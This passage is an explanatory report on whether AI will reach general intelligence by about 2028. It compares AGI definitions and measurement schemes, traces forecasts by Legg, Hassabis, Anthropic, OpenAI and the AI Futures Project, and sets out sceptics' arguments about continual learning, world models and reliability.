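# Whether AI Will Reach General Intelligence by About 2028, and How Governance Should Prepare

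## What "general intelligence by 2028" would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made building it its mission, and other developers share the aim. Some of their leaders and some independent forecasters expect AGI by about 2028, while large panels of experts expect it around the middle of the century. The two groups disagree about the technology, but they are also often forecasting different things.

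The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that would rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory), independently coined it in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and notes that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, a chart of individual forecasts, warns that some forecasters have used different definitions at different times.

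### The definitions in use

OpenAI wrote its definition into its charter in 2018. Legg explained his in an interview, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises. Katja Grace and colleagues put two definitions to AI researchers in a large survey in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of that review, and its human authors checked it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports on the institute's standing panel of experts, gives a stricter definition. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs two AGI questions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks milestones towards AGI inside an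 AI company.

| Term | What the system must do | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with a high degree of autonomy | OpenAI charter |
| Minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do | Legg |
| Full AGI | Cover the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies | Legg |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Outperform humans at every task, unaided | 2023 survey |
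| Full automation of labour | Take over every occupation | 2023 survey |
| AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Weakly general AI | Pass a fixed list of tests, none of them physical | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | Pass a harder list that includes robotics | Metaculus |
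| Automated coder | Be so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Be so good that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best humans working without AI | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |

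The table's definitions compare AI with people of very different skill levels. A system that can plan a trip, follow a set of written instructions and spot the mistake in a household budget is on its way to minimal AGI. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it would have to outperform a very good actuary, editor and tax lawyer, each at their own job. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme grades systems against people skilled at the task. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" one beats the 90th, and a superintelligent one beats everyone. The scheme's 2025 update rated the systems of the time as "emerging", one level below competent.

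Definitions can also depend on price and availability. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems, so a model that its developer keeps in-house does not qualify, however capable it is. OpenAI's charter has no such condition. The company has not always used the charter's wording, either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the much looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles the company issued in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI.

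An advantage of the Metaculus questions is that someone can settle them. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues that the definition including robotics is both too strict and too lax. Robots lag behind software, so the physical test could delay the date until long after AI can do remote office jobs. But the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still fail at most of those jobs. Sarma and colleagues think the need for checkable criteria narrows the target and so probably makes the forecast dates on such platforms earlier.

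Looser wordings avoid that problem but are vague. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is unclear until someone specifies what exceptions "virtually" allows. The same reader called layoffs a terrible measure for the automated-coder milestone, because labour law restricts them, and proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which would at least give a figure that could be taken from its accounts.

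### How far the wording moves the date

The 2023 survey shows the effect at its most extreme. Its median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, while its median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Both dates were much earlier than in the 2022 edition, which gave 2060 and 2164. The 2023 results are now out of date, since the respondents answered before most of the systems that drive today's forecasts existed.

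Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in one place by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another as a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the question changes form. Framing probably explains much of the gap, because occupations consist of tasks, and 69 years is a long time to keep employing people after machines do every task better. They also report that a change of framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Readers should therefore check what each forecaster was asked before concluding that one who says 2030 and another who says 2045 disagree about AI.

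### Expert at one thing, helpless at the next

Definitions matter more because AI abilities improve unevenly. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) gives examples from the models of 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but models failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do work that would take a junior software engineer hours, but it could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in hard mathematics examinations but failed in peculiar ways when told to sell T-shirts online.

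Researchers call this pattern the "jagged frontier". According to Negele and colleagues, models do best where clean, machine-readable data is abundant, as in coding and formal mathematics, and worse where a job requires experience or common sense, or has an ill-defined goal.

Particular weaknesses can disappear fast, though. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve and that the best models of March 2026 almost entirely failed. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, examines recorded games to show where two later models' reasoning failed. By September 2026, the foundation had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the test's standard set-up. A list of things AI cannot do is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless it is recent.

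### Two attempts to measure generality

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow their yardstick from intelligence testing. For them an AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They work from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from over a century of test results and that shaped most modern IQ tests. From it they take ten abilities:

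- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score and breaks down into narrower skills, which anyone can test by giving a system tasks by hand. A total of 100% means AGI.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% describes a system that is now several generations old.

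The total also hides something. Because the ten marks simply add up, a system could reach 90% with no capacity to form a lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence means adequacy in every domain, and varies how the marks combine. With each ability scored x from 0 to 1, a generalised average is

AGI_p = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The value of p sets how far strength in one area can make up for failure in another. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. As p falls, low marks reduce the score more, so the same ten marks give 49% at p = ½. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten marks multiplied together, and GPT-5 scores zero because one of its marks is zero.

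Such a score also does not show that a system meets the economic definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychometric approach with fixing its ten domains in advance, which stops a system from passing on a favourable subset, but notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether answering well when prompted is enough. A system might score 100% and still be unable to complete a project unsupervised. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They aim to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

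Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell, Legg and colleagues published in March 2026, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testing has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks it has not seen, and an outside party verifies the results. Second, they give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. Third, they plot where the system falls in the human range on each faculty, without combining the results into a single score.

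A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. One that scores above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on every faculty, which comes close to Legg's minimal AGI. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, though the paper calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

So far the paper offers only a plan for measurement. It profiles three hypothetical systems and gives no scores for real ones. If a system may search the internet during a memory test, the test measures searching. The paper proposes giving human participants the same tools as the machine, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves unclear what the result measures. It also describes existing tests as insufficient. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition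 to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps, including learning and metacognition, with results due on 1 June 2026.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Some researchers argue that if AI abilities stay uneven, "when will AGI arrive?" has no answer, because there is no single quantity to measure against a threshold and no agreed way to combine the separate abilities into one. A related worry is that the field resembles what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners do not yet share standards for what counts as evidence, so more data might not settle the dispute.

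Sarma and colleagues reply that defining AGI as expert-level performance on all tasks remains coherent however uneven AI's abilities are, because the unevenness only means that AI has not yet passed human level everywhere. They concede that progress short of that point is hard to interpret. A system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. They advise tracking several capabilities and stating exactly what each forecast predicts.

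The reply works for "every task" but less well for "most economically valuable work", because "most" depends on how the work is counted and weighted, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given system qualifies. For many purposes, whether it qualifies may matter little. A system well short of AGI on every definition in the table could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, as the same authors note.

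### A capability, its use and its effects

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast date could refer to. The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into widely used products or ways of working. The third is the start of societal transformation, when large-scale effects appear in productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic effects. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

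How long the gaps between these events will last is disputed, but the definitions already refer to different events. Legg's minimal AGI depends only on capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also sets requirements on price and commercial availability, so its date falls closer to deployment. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition matters to governments because safety rules need to be ready when a dangerous capability exists, while Sarma and colleagues think labour and education policy can follow observed economic change.

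### Reading the numbers

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. A group's median is usually the middle of its members' answers. Neither is a prediction that the event will happen on that date, and a median of 2035 can still leave a real chance that it happens by 2028.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results are a good example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the institute's demanding definition, will exist before 2100 in the judgement of most of the panel. If it does, the median date is 2050. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the chance of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it comes at all this century multiplied by the chance that it has come by then if so:

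0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

That is roughly 40%. By the same calculation, the panel's conditional 25% by 2039 becomes about 20%, and its 75% by 2065 becomes about 60%. The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximations because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions, and the expert who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

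Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between the panel's figures and Legg's even chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Minimal AGI is a far lower bar, but Legg also expects more capable systems sooner than the panel does. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI, which could match humanity's exceptional achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. That would put it in the early 2030s. The panel gives only about a one-in-five chance that a system will outperform very good professionals at desk work by 2039.

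"By 2028" can mean before 1 January 2028 or by 31 December 2028, and forecasters do not always specify which. A system that arrived in August 2028 would meet only the later deadline. From December 2026, the earlier deadline leaves about one year to prepare and the later one about two.

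## The case that it arrives by about 2028

People who expect AGI by about 2028 get there by two routes. Some extend the past few years of progress forward. Others think AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would make past progress too slow a guide. Put together, and as strongly as its holders put it, the case goes like this:

1. Measured AI abilities have grown steadily for years, and faster since 2024.
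2. Computing power, money and better training methods, which drive that growth, will keep increasing for at least two more years.
3. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so progress should speed up further.
4. None of the abilities AI still lacks looks harder to supply than those it has already gained.
5. General systems are therefore likely by about 2028.

Few people give all of this equal weight. Shane Legg has relied from the start on growth in computing power and data. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, draws confidence from agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, but he also names abilities that AI still lacks. The AI Futures Project puts most weight on AI doing AI research. If the group is right, the missing abilities matter less, because automated researchers could work on developing them.

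### Growth that has to last two more years

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger base models, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for right answers), more time to think about each question, and software that lets a model work through a task in stages. His October 2026 follow-up, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), found that all four were still working. About half of his numerical projections were on track, and progress had outpaced the rest. In a separate forecast he had guessed that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

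Estimates from early 2025 show how fast the inputs were growing. The compute that developers used to train leading models was increasing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it go about three times as far. The two multiply:

4 × 3 = 12 times as much effective compute per year, or 12 × 12 = 144 times in two years

Developers can't keep that up for long, since the same estimates had them running into limits on money and researchers around 2030. People who hold this view therefore tend to think that AGI will either arrive within a few years or take much longer.

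Sceptics accept the growth but question whether it will last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue. This is a stronger objection to a forecast for 2035 than to one for 2028, which needs only two more years of growth. It is harder to say whether two more years would be enough.

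### Whether the remaining gaps are ordinary ones

No one has a good way to measure how hard it will be to give AI an ability it lacks, so people who expect general intelligence by about 2028 argue from precedent. Their best example is mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with the company's Claude model.

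The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

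*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes AI systems completing programming tasks that would take people months or years. In one case, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run) almost entirely by itself.

But "easy-to-verify" is an important qualification. A computer can check a proof or run a compiler's tests, so a model that fails can easily try again. Few jobs have results that can be checked this way. AI also cannot shorten the physical experiments on which much of chemistry and biology depends.

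Hassabis lists some gaps that are harder to check. In an April 2026 interview, he named continual learning, memory over long tasks, reasoning without basic errors, and greater consistency. Continual learning is close to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The precedents make it unwise to bet that any particular gap will stay open, but they are weaker evidence that all of them will close by a particular year.

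### Legg's forecast, 2011 to 2026

Legg's forecast is much older than the present AI boom. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001 and came to believe its claims that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that people would then have a strong incentive to find learning algorithms that could use both. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* dates his public forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, to a 2011 blog post. He made an exception for events like a nuclear war.

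Fifteen years later, in September 2026, he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was premature to claim that AGI already existed.

An unchanged number can conceal a changed mind. Suppose that someone in 2011 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving before late 2026 and a further 30% chance of arriving between then and the end of 2028. If it has not come by late 2026, the first 20 points are gone, and the chance for the remaining period is

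30 / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

To stay at 50%, that person must have seen evidence that made arrival in the last two years seem more likely than it did in 2011. The split is hypothetical, but the same logic applies to any forecast that included some chance of arrival in the intervening years.

At the end of November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his probability of AGI from 50% to 65%, amid the results in mathematics and physics. The magazine neither quotes him nor says whether he meant minimal or full AGI. Its Russian phrase for the deadline most naturally means "before 2028". If he meant that strictly, he also brought the deadline forward by a year, so the change is larger than 15 points suggests. If he meant "by 2028" as before, he became moderately more confident in the same forecast.

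To pass Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system would first have to complete a broad set of tasks that people can typically do. Teams with full access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points for months, and would have to find none, as The Decoder reports. So even if minimal AGI existed by late 2028, nobody could confirm it by this method until 2029.

### Hassabis moves from the 2030s to 2028 or 2029

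Hassabis has changed his date more often. In January 2025 he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. By December 2025 he was saying five to ten years. He repeated that range at Davos in January 2026, where he gave a definition of AGI that almost no existing system would meet. It requires all human cognitive abilities, including the kind that produced general relativity or a new genre of art, and physical intelligence.

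In May 2026, Google's AI chief estimated that human-level AI would arrive in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it was two to three years away, which means 2028 to 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His latest estimate is earlier than those he gave last winter, but within the range he gave at the start of 2025.

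In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's methods, compared Hassabis's January and May statements. Marcus accepts the January definition and thinks AI is nowhere near it. He expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis himself gave.

If Hassabis kept the same definition of AGI, then within nine months he went from thinking that today's systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of great scientists to thinking that AI would match it in two or three years. He may have relaxed the definition a little. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and puts it "only a few short years away". That definition does not mention sport or robotics, but it still says "all", so his forecast is much bolder than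 Legg's even odds on minimal AGI.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given some of the earliest dates. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were close, "in the next 2-3 years". Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Amodei uses that term roughly to mean systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields.

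Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. Its author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

Some people in the industry no longer forecast a date for AGI because they think it has already arrived. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. A year later an interviewer told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" it. By September 2026 executives at both OpenAI and Nvidia had claimed that AGI had arrived, and Legg called these claims premature. Such statements depend so heavily on a loose definition of AGI that they add little to the case for 2028.

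### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The most detailed version of the argument is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that human researchers can't keep up. In the scenario, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

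Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* for the team's central estimate. In a November 2025 note, the team explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, because those years are individually unlikely but together hold much of the probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had later medians.

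Since then Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their medians repeatedly, and the milestone has changed along the way.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2027 or 2028, depending on the model |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2029, after an update to one model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
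| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The 2025 entries come from AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which also shows how wide the uncertainty around a median can be. One of Lifland's models had a median of 2027 and an 80% range of 2025 to 2039. After the May update, the range was 2026 to 2052.

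AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, its largest move towards later dates. Much of the delay came from the group now expecting AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. The 2034 date that press reports then attributed to him fits a later milestone such as superintelligence, for which the model gave separate dates.

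In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo (2026) explained that newly tested models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He was also so impressed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must be able to handle, from three years of skilled human work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on developers' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, but the dates hardly changed.

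### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this the biggest single influence on their new forecast. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI", the milestone they treat as AGI, at between 35% and 65% before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They are urging developers to slow down, so if developers did and the milestones didn't arrive on time, that would not show the forecasts were wrong.

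They estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas are worth trying, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
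| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a general index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it first looks because they share much of their evidence. Most start from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up or automates work at AI companies, particularly Anthropic. If those estimates are too high, most of the dates are too early. The forecasters themselves warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

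The February date deserves particular caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, produced a speed-up this large by November 2026 in less than 4% of runs. The group gets the February date by keeping only those runs, so the forecast relies on outcomes it had recently thought implausible. The date also gets later when the runs must match a smaller speed-up in May. The group looked for the reason its model had gone wrong and could not reach a firm conclusion. The reported speed-up may also be wrong.

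Lifland said his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast should move earlier, but not by that much. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

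The new forecast also depends on automated research leading quickly to general ability. An AI that beats the best people at designing and training models might still be poor at running a hospital department. AI Futures expects better models to follow soon and close such gaps. Even so, it puts the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at no more than 35% to 65%, which is much less certainty than the headlines about 2027 suggest.

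### Who gains from an early date

An early date for AGI helps a developer raise money and recruit staff, which is a reason to discount what developers say. Hassabis made a similar complaint in January, when he rejected Altman's suggestion and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. But he has also acknowledged choosing some of his own urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, as Tom's Guide reports. That motive is more respectable than selling shares, but he still chose those words for their effect.

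Legg is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since he published his date about three years before Google bought DeepMind. The usual reply to the charge, however, is that people with nothing to sell have changed their forecasts in the same direction. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause, which their investors would be unlikely to welcome. In 2025 it moved its forecast to later dates, even though earlier dates would have better supported its call for urgent action. The Redwood researcher also reported, in the post on programming tasks, that new models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations.

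These people are fairly independent financially but less so socially. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition, by his and Kokotajlo's account, which is a better credential than most in this debate. He and Kokotajlo both commented on the Redwood post about Anthropic's forecast, as did Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking only for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Like the AI Futures authors, he wants development to slow down.

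METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff held Anthropic shares when it reported. But its evidence depended on access granted by Anthropic, and one co-author received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that changed so many forecasts. OpenAI then published fuller data on its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. When several forecasters revise their forecasts because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

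Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, AI experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd has long argued for early dates, but he scored his own forecasts too, and the benchmark results are public. He suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Extending Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but even an estimate based on a leader's forecast puts most of the range after 2028.

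## The case that current methods are missing something

Sceptics of a 2028 date mostly dispute the claim, used in the case for it, that no ability AI still lacks looks harder to add than those it has already gained. They think that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack some abilities because of how they work, and that more data and computing power won't help. If they are right, AGI requires a new method, and nobody can use past trends to predict when researchers will discover one.

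In early 2025 the majority view, at least among academics, was that current methods were missing something. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question did not define a current approach. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, and software that lets a model work for days. Someone who answered "unlikely" could see those additions as more scaling or as the new ideas they thought AI needed, so the 76% is best read as a record of opinion at that time.

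### Learning that lasts

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model learns nothing lasting from its users. It can use new information only while that information is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When a task involves more text than the window can hold, the usual remedy is to have the model write notes and read them later.

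Notes work better for facts than for skills. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one attempt and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try.

An alternative is to keep training the model while it works. But changing the weights to store something new tends to damage the knowledge already stored in them, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the model learned from one client, the developer would also have to keep it from revealing that client's secrets to another.

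This design explains why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. How much the gap matters depends on the job. A model with a well-kept file of notes can behave much like a colleague who remembers last week, but a file may never be enough for jobs in which a new employee needs a year to become useful.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong place to start. In talks he compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and whose eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second:

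16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A young child has seen about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. From what they have seen, the child has learned that objects fall, block one another and continue to exist when hidden. The comparison is loose, because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. LeCun argues that this repetition makes the world learnable.

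He has also argued that language models can't produce long, correct answers. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes an error on one token in a thousand, its chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error is about one in 22,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them.

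His alternative is a "world model" that learns mainly from observation. It turns video into a compact summary and learns to predict the next summary rather than every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the flutter of leaves. To act, it predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. In 2025 Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The system could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to it. This is an impressive result from so little robot data, but the system is still far from general.

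LeCun's objection matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical skill, such as the one Hassabis gave in January 2026. It matters much less for a definition limited to desk work, unless, as LeCun thinks, desk work depends on a kind of common sense that a system can learn only from experience of the physical world.

### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable because they do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on those that don't. He made this argument in 1998 and repeated it in a Royal Society lecture in October 2025 that R&D World covered. His examples included image generators that drew five hands when asked for three, and wiring diagrams that could kill anyone who followed them.

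Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with separate components, including ones that follow explicit rules. He would also build more specialised tools like AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. He doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has publicly praised Marcus for his long campaign on the limits of language models. But Sutton is best known for "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's remedy. The sceptics agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is, so their agreement is a poor guide to how long it will take to find.

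Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that current models fail at some very basic tasks. He still expects AGI within a couple of years. He expects its performance to be uneven, but good enough even at its worst for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus doubts that more training will raise the worst performance to that level.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was thinking of a system that a company could employ like an intern. He said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, handled images and sound poorly, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing all of this would take about ten years.

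Part of his reasoning came from Tesla, where he saw how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a dependable product. In his experience, going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. The added reliability matters in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%.

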